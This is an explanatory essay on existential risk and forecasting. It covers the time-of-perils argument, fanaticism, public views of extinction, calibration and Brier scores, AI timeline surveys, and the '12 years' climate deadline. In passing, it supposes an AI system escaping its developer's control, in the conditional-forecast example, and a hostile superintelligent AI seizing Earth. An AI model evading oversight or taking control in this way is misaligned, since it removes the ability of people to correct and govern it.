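| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
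|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(The text of his draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

The stakes depend on how long the danger lasts. If existential risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the days she has left.

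Ending the danger sooner can therefore be worth more than reducing it now. If the later risk is 0.1%, shortening the dangerous period from five centuries to two would be worth about 310*v*, almost forty times as much as the 10% cut in this century's risk.

To rely on the time of perils hypothesis, people need evidence that the risk will fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands within a few centuries and then stay low. Thorstad examined three arguments for this and found none sufficient.

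Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how much it would reduce the risk. He gives the example of international unity, which would lead governments to protect everyone rather than only their own citizens. A country with 5% of the world's population would then have only twenty times as many people to protect, and India or China fewer than seven times as many. That would be a real improvement, but far too small to produce the very low later risk on which the argument depends.

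Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending eventually drives existential risk towards zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI or engineered pathogens think it comes from new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. Governments have a reason to leave the cost to others, because every country benefits when one of them makes the world safer.

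Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes together. A hostile superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but people will not build them for many millennia.

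Thorstad left out the important argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by letting a single authority manage every other risk. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation with fully developed technology would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make and be better at foreseeing threats. These are reasons to expect the risk to fall, but they don't establish how far or when.

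Someone can doubt the time of perils and still base her priorities on it. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 160*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 16*v*. Nearly all of that value comes from the time of perils, even though she thinks it is unlikely.

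### Tiny chances of vast gains

Bostrom took this reasoning much further. He calculated that if most future minds run on computers, there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He argued that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives.

Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this stage. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh anything else. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it for disasters as the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

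Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In one version of a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. She accepts an offer to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks as good as the first. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night.

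Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory requires giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one. A timid theory permits, in some cases, refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory permits preferring each option in a sequence to the one before it without preferring the last to the first.

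In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues instead that formal decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This avoids the absurd result, but leaves people to judge for themselves when a value is too large to use.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all work on existential risk. A 10% or even 0.1% chance of extinction is not tiny by the standards of this debate, and governments prepare for floods that are less likely than that in any given year. A single donor, however, may change the probability by only one part in a billion. If she ignores all chances below one in a million, she will give nothing. A thousand donors like her could together change the probability by one in a million, yet each would have the same reason to give nothing. It is more defensible to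 judge the whole programme first and then ask whether the donor's share of it is good value. This approach doesn't apply to the woman with the tickets, because her choice isn't part of a larger programme.

### What the lives of people today can justify

Governments may not need to settle how much the size of what is at risk should count. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks than they do now.

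An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose a country of 100 million people will pay up to $5 million for each life it expects to save, whether through safer roads or better hospitals. A programme that cuts the chance of a catastrophe killing the whole population by 0.01 percentage points would save 10,000 lives in expectation, so the country should pay up to $50 billion for it. This calculation leaves out people not yet born and people abroad, but a government could add whatever its citizens would be willing to pay to protect them.

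Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government should not rely on the case based on future generations, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation, which voters would be unlikely to accept. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the same 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive.

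Cost-benefit analysis avoids that conclusion and can justify spending on both the flu and the pathogen, but it ranks them equally, giving no priority to extinction as such. It also depends on knowing how much a programme would reduce the risk. If the true reduction in the example were a hundred times smaller, the programme would be worth only $500 million.

### How people judge extinction

Parfit's guess about public opinion was right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone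 dying. Choosing the second meant they found extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly varied the description. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The last version described a long and extraordinarily happy future for humanity if it survived. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

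| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among the public, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation.

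Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long-term future. The zebra and sterilisation results fit this explanation because both versions make the immediate suffering of human victims less prominent. The reminder's effect is harder to interpret because it gave participants the main argument for finding extinction uniquely bad as well as drawing their attention to the future. Even with the reminder, only half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. More did so when told that the future would be very good, but this changed the facts they were judging. Someone who expects the future to be about as good as the present, as the average American in a separate survey of 183 people did, can consistently give a different answer when not told this.

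The 71 committed participants came from effective altruism and existential-risk groups, so many probably already knew Parfit's argument. We can't tell from their answers whether this belief led them to the cause or resulted from their involvement in it.

People who think human extinction would be very bad may still not make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

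Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% among 143 people in China, while respondents' median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%. The typical respondent in either country would therefore consider a 20% chance too low, although it would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths among people now alive.

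They then tried to change these judgements. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This reduced the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, some of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their priorities were also the same as those of the untrained group, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

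## What does a well-calibrated estimate of time and impact look like?

People can only rank dangers by probability and stakes if the probabilities deserve some trust. With ordinary events, such as floods or elections, anyone can check a forecaster by comparing what she said with what happened. She is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, those she gives 60% happen about six times in ten, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, because if she gives a flood a 10% chance and it comes, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten.

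### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people very little. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast whether a river will flood in each of 100 months, and it floods in 20 of them. Anna knows only the long-run average, so she says 20% every month. She is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to move the furniture upstairs. Ben says 100% for 20 months and 0% for the other 80. His forecasts are as sharp as possible, meaning as close as they can be to 0% or 100%. But he is poorly calibrated, because the river floods in only 10 of the months he gave 100%, and in 10 of the months he gave 0%.

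The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across all forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Each of the 20 floods adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to Anna's total, and each of the 80 dry months adds 0.04. Her score is the average, (12.8 + 3.2)/100 = 0.16. Ben was completely wrong in 20 months, each of which adds 1 to his total, so he scores 0.20. He does worse than Anna although he knows more about the river. If he had said 50% for the months he thought dangerous and 12.5% for the rest, matching how often floods came in each group, he would have scored about 0.14 and beaten her.

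For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. Such comparisons are only fair if everyone answers the same questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, an AI bot placed 33rd both against 1,130 people and against the 54 of them who had taken part most, so everyone ahead of it was a frequent forecaster. It probably ranked high in the larger field in large part because most people answered few questions.

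The Brier score is a poor test of forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.01%. The first forecaster's score will be better by an average of only about 0.0001, the square of the difference between the two forecasts. There is also a 60% chance that 50 years will pass without the disaster, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score.

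### Why nobody can score their own extinction forecast

Someone who gives a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 will probably never learn how her forecast scored. Nobody will be left to score it if extinction happens, and most of today's forecasters will have died by 2100 even if it doesn't.

Paying forecasters for accuracy would make their estimates of extinction risk worse. They could collect the money only if humanity survived, and in that case the best-scoring answer is 0%, so a forecaster who believed the risk was 20% would earn most by answering 0%.

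Survival would also be weak evidence for a low forecast. If a reader finds forecasts of 20% and 0.1% equally credible, survival should raise her credence in the lower one only from 50% to 56%.

Experts can disagree indefinitely when there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so two people could summarise the same answers with figures that differ threefold.

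Kauk then put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement isn't evidence of calibration, since copies of a single guess would agree even more closely. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

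### What researchers can test instead

Researchers can still test forecasters on questions that will have answers within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and writing arguments meant to improve one another's accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

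Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

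The four AI results are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they look because the same advances in language models caused all of them. Together they amount to little more than one surprise, though a large one. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple assumptions, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

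The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Short-term questions should be more informative when they concern a step on the way to the danger. Some experts expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, so the institute wrote questions about that mechanism and put them to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the questions.

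METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the longest software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the institute asked the panel what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen most of the way to the median expert's year-end forecast.

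Other recent comparisons of forecasts with outcomes give similar results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were also too slow. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a better result for respondents to its survey a year earlier. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI tests, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. The respondents had unusually early timelines, which made their forecasts more accurate because progress was fast but would make them less accurate in a slow period.

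Conditional forecasts link the probability of extinction, which can't be scored, to short-term events. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction from AI this century at 5%. She says she would raise this to 10% if an AI system escaped its developer's control for a month before 2030, and lower it to 3.75% if none did. If she gives such an escape a 20% chance, her answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 5. In 2030 others can score the 20% forecast and check whether she revises her extinction estimate as she said she would, though they still won't know whether 5% was right.

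A third method asks people to predict other people's answers. Organisers can pay each forecaster within weeks for guessing the median estimate of a separate group working on the same question. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for matching the group even when the group is wrong. People may also be poor judges of how far they agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a wide range of dates for AI that can do every task better than people, yet only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about it.

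A forecast of a vote can differ from the forecaster's own probability for the event. If a panelist is certain that a fifth of her colleagues will describe AI progress in 2030 as "rapid", she should predict 20% for the vote, however likely she thinks rapid progress is.

### What a usable estimate should state

Anyone who publishes an estimate can make it much easier to check and use by including the following information. The figures are invented.

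| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | An engineered pathogen kills at least 1% of humanity within two years |
| The full distribution | 2% by 2030, 6% by 2040, 15% by 2100, 85% not this century |
| The policies it assumes | No new controls on the sale of synthetic DNA (with strict controls, 9% by 2100) |
| The date of the estimate | 1 November 2026 |
| Earlier versions | November 2025: 1.5% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, raised after new laboratory results |

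The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast can depend on how the event is defined. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is presumably made up of tasks and the dates should be close.

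Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the two groups' forecasts. They told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also asked the occupations group about specific jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. Respondents to that survey put the 50% date for occupations 122 years away, far later than for tasks.

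The form of the question also affects the estimate. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For AI that can do every task, the date given a 50% chance was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Questions about the size of the risk seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that three of the four versions of the extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and the other gave 10%.

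Researchers also use the same label for different events. AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a similar term, "human-level machine intelligence", for machines that can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. "AGI" is looser still. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% of 103 researchers polled in October 2026 said AGI already exists. The next table compares that poll with three others.

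| Source | What AI must be able to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
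| AI Futures Project survey | Every cognitive task, better than people | Median 2030 |
| Playtech, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists now |

The 68-year gap between estimates of 2030 and 2098 mostly reflects different definitions, so a fair comparison uses answers to the same question. For example, the answer to the AI Impacts tasks question moved from 2047 in 2023 to 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the median answer to the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

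The 2026 panel's forecast also shows why readers need the whole distribution. The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. By the same calculation, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions as if one person had answered them all. The forecast is also about a vote, because the institute asked whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists.

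A range of experts' best guesses leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's answers accounted for the other half. The method of combining answers matters most for the early dates that emergency planners need. The usual analysis of the AI Impacts tasks question gives a 20% chance by 2031. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the tasks and occupations answers and uses medians instead of means, which moves the 20% date to 2048.

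A forecast about a preventable danger also depends on what people do about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds, revising their answers after seeing each other's. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). If governments take those precautions and no catastrophe happens, that won't show that the higher forecasts were wrong.

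An estimate can be much older than its publication date. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024. Its 2042 date therefore doesn't reflect the Olympiad result or anything else that happened in the 21 months before publication. Portfolio notes that the sample also probably contains too few researchers from leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

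### One figure for doom or a range of outcomes?

Two people can give the same probability of "doom" but mean different outcomes over different periods. In September 2026 the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. The median AI researcher's estimate in December 2024 was also 10%, but it included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and had no deadline.

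The word "catastrophe" is also unclear. The 272 experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and the catastrophic level began at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but that is about one in 8,200 of the people alive today. IDM mentions in the same article that an earlier tournament put extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Readers could mistake this for a lower estimate of the same danger, although it describes a far worse event over a much longer period. Kauk points out that the tournament's superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of about ten, which the single figure doesn't show.

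A table of outcomes avoids much of this confusion. The following two invented forecasts cover one danger up to 2050.

| Outcome | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 million deaths | 90% | 90% |
| 1 million to 100 million deaths | 8% | 1% |
| 100 million to 820 million deaths (10% of humanity) | 1.5% | 1% |
| More than 820 million deaths, but humanity recovers | 0.3% | 3% |
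| Most people survive, but humanity permanently loses control of its future | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 3% |

Both forecasters would say there is a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or something worse, but Forecaster 1 puts existential risk (the sum of the last two rows) at 0.2% and Forecaster 2 puts it at 5%. If we take 10 million, 300 million, 2 billion and 8.2 billion as typical death tolls for the rows that involve mass deaths, Forecaster 1 expects about 20 million deaths and Forecaster 2 about 309 million. Neither total includes the permanent loss of control, so anyone who cares about humanity's long-term prospects needs to see that row separately.

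They would also disagree about what to do. Most of Forecaster 1's 10% covers disasters that hospitals, food stocks and emergency services could make less deadly, while most of Forecaster 2's covers outcomes from which recovery would be very difficult or impossible. Forecaster 2 should therefore put more into prevention.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for a similar spread of answers about AI's overall impact, good or bad. On its ten-level scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For 2040, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. A reader who saw only the most likely level, 8, would miss the 30% they gave to smaller impacts and the 35% they gave to larger ones.

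### When the predicted date keeps moving back

With a steady hazard rate, as in the nuclear war example, the median wait stays the same after each year without the event, so the median date must move one year later. People often lose faith in a forecaster whose predicted date keeps moving later, but in this case she would be wrong to keep her original date.

With other distributions, the date moves at a different speed. Each forecaster in this table starts 2027 with a median date of 2047.

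| What the forecaster believes at the start of 2027 | Median date now | Median date after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The event will happen by 2067 and is equally likely at any time before then | 2047 | 2049.5 |
| The hazard is a constant 3.4% a year | 2047 | 2052 |
| The event has been possible for 20 years, and there is always a 50% chance that the total wait will double | 2047 | 2057 |

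The last belief might suit someone who has very little idea how hard a technology is to build. For every year that passes without it, her predicted arrival date moves two years later. She is following her original belief exactly, even though the repeated delays look like excuses.

A better test of bias uses the probability of the event by a fixed date. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year. At the start of 2027, the chance of the event by the end of 2031 is 41%. If 2027 is quiet, the chance falls to 34%, and if the event happens, it rises to 100%. The probability-weighted average is 0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 100%, or 41%. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore expect her probability to fall in most years but not on average, because if she expected it to fall on average, she should already have lowered it.

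For a single forecaster who assumes a steady hazard, we can also count how many median waits have passed without the event. Suppose she always says there is an even chance of the event within five years. Even if she is right about the hazard, the first five years will pass without the event about half the time. But the chance of 25 quiet years, or five median waits, would be only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so if nothing has happened by then, her critics have a good case that her hazard rate is too high. If she had said 20 years each time, the same quiet period would have had a 42% chance and would be only weak evidence against her estimate.

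Forecasters can also show bias in how they respond to news. If they keep revising in the same direction, they are probably changing their minds too slowly. The AI Impacts surveys have shown some sign of this since 2022. The date in the third row of the table is calculated as 122 years from 2016, and all the other dates are as reported.

| Year of survey | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
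| 50% date for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date for every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Quiet years alone would have moved them later, so respondents must have seen enough progress to outweigh that effect. The tournament and Todd's scoring also suggest that most people had underestimated how fast AI would advance. However, two revisions are very few, each survey had a different sample, and the dates for occupations had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

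Bias is easier to detect when the same people answer the same question again. In the institute's 2026 panel, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact twice, nine months apart. The average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But most people stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the averages rise again in later rounds, the institute will have better evidence that panelists are adjusting too slowly.

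Individual forecasters can keep the same kind of record. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, publishes dated updates with its reasons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began to use two new kinds of evidence, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns, because they thought METR's measure had serious weaknesses. The title of a November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". Readers can use the published reasons to check whether the project is responding to new evidence, changing its method or correcting an earlier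 mistake.

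## Does a deadline make people act?

Even when forecasters publish a range of dates, the public may hear only one. That happened in October 2018, when headlines turned an estimate by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) into a 12-year deadline. Campaigners hoped the deadline would make people act, while critics feared it would backfire. Researchers have since tested how deadlines affect attitudes, clicks and donations, but their experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether anyone kept acting.

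### How a range became "12 years"

Asayama and colleagues trace the slogan back to the UN climate convention of 1992, in which governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming would be dangerous. Over the following decades, 2 °C became the usual limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5 °C as a more ambitious one. Scientists then converted these limits into carbon budgets. The last step was to calculate how long warming at the current rate would take to reach a limit. For 1.5 °C, the panel estimated 12 to 34 years from 2018.

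The year 2030 had a second source. According to *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021), the same IPCC report found that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require global CO2 emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. So 2030 was both the earliest likely date for reaching the threshold and a milestone on the way to avoiding it. Neither meant that action after 2030 would be useless.

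"We have 12 years left" changed the panel's estimate in three ways. It replaced a range with its early end, 2030, ten years before the central estimate of about 2040. It gave the date as time remaining instead of as a calendar year. It also treated 1.5 °C as a point of no return. Only the second change left the forecast intact, because "within 12 years" and "by 2030" meant the same thing in 2018.

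The slogan spread quickly among activists, and American politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and John Kerry repeated it. Asayama and colleagues link the headlines to the school strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the US Green New Deal proposal. The timing alone can't show how much the deadline contributed. Greta Thunberg, for instance, began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published its report.

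Some organisations turned the deadline into a clock. The Mercator Research Institute in Germany runs one that counts down the seconds until the carbon budget runs out. It looks like the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 to warn about nuclear war. The time on the Doomsday Clock is a metaphor, which experts reset once a year, whereas the Mercator clock shows an actual estimate. However, the carbon budget is too uncertain to predict even the year it will run out.

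### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues raised several objections to the 2030 deadline but did not test them. One is that policymakers may extend a deadline instead of meeting it. They could let warming pass 1.5 °C for a while and count the target as met if the temperature later came back down. Or they could use solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. This would hold the temperature steady while emissions continued, but Asayama and colleagues compare it to borrowing time, because the geoengineering would have to continue unless people removed huge amounts of CO2 from the air.

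Eight years after the IPCC report, emissions are nowhere near 45% lower. They might have been higher without the deadline, but we can't observe that. Researchers now publish countdowns for 1.7 °C and 2 °C too. Reporting several thresholds is good scientific practice and doesn't show that anyone is changing the target, but it would make the 1.5 °C deadline easy to replace when it expires.

The 2030 deadline also lacked much of what makes ordinary deadlines work. Someone filing a tax return knows what to do, can do it alone and will be fined if she is late. No single person or government could complete the task set for 2030, and nobody had the authority to punish the world for missing it. The success of deadlines at work or school is therefore weak evidence that a global deadline will change behaviour.

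Another objection is that a deadline narrows attention. Asayama and colleagues draw on research into the psychology of scarcity. According to this research, people who are short of something focus on the immediate need, neglect everything else and borrow too much. Governments rushing to meet a climate deadline might similarly judge policies only by whether they meet the numerical target, and overlook whether they are fair or sustainable.

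That psychological research has not held up well. When O'Donnell and colleagues repeated a set of scarcity experiments in 2021, most of the results were not close to statistically significant. The replications that succeeded generally tested how a shortage of money affects economic decisions, according to a passage from their work quoted in FORRT's *Stuck in Time*, an entry in a database of replications. A government short of years to cut emissions is in a very different position from a person short of money. The worry about policy could still be right for a simpler reason, which is that officials judged on one number have an incentive to neglect the others.

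After the IPCC report, campaigners persuaded parliaments, cities and universities to declare a climate emergency. Asayama and colleagues raise a third objection to deadlines: they fear that others could use the language of emergency to justify solar geoengineering or more authoritarian government. They give no example of a government that has done so, and declaring an emergency is not the same as passing a law that gives ministers exceptional powers. The danger is speculative, but it matters to anyone who warns about existential risk, because a permanent totalitarian regime would itself be an existential catastrophe and a warning that helped one to take power could do more harm than good.

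Asayama and colleagues consider the loss of credibility a more fundamental problem. A countdown implies that disaster will strike at the deadline, so if 2030 passes without an obvious one, people may conclude that the scientists were wrong. Even if warming reaches 1.5 °C around then, as Forster and colleagues expect, the public could remember the slogan as a false alarm, because it was a warning of catastrophe, while the IPCC had only estimated when the temperature would pass a threshold. No experiment can measure this loss of trust before the date arrives, and the evidence on whether false alarms make people stop responding comes from other kinds of warning.

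Finally, Asayama and colleagues argue that deadlines appeal mainly to people who are already worried and alienate everyone else. An experiment can test this claim straight away, unlike the claim about lost credibility.

### An experiment with the "12 years" message

The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse, who tested the effect of a climate deadline on more than 1,000 members of an online survey panel. They randomly divided participants into three groups. One read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change. Another read an article that mentioned the deadline but rejected it, arguing that action at any time makes a difference. The control group read nothing.

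People who read the deadline article saw climate change as a more severe threat than the control group did and were more supportive of making it a government priority. They also had greater response efficacy, which is confidence that they could do something about the problem, individually and together. If the groups were about equal in size, a difference between two of them had to be roughly 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) to be statistically significant, so the effects were at least that large in this sample. An effect of 0.15 is still small.

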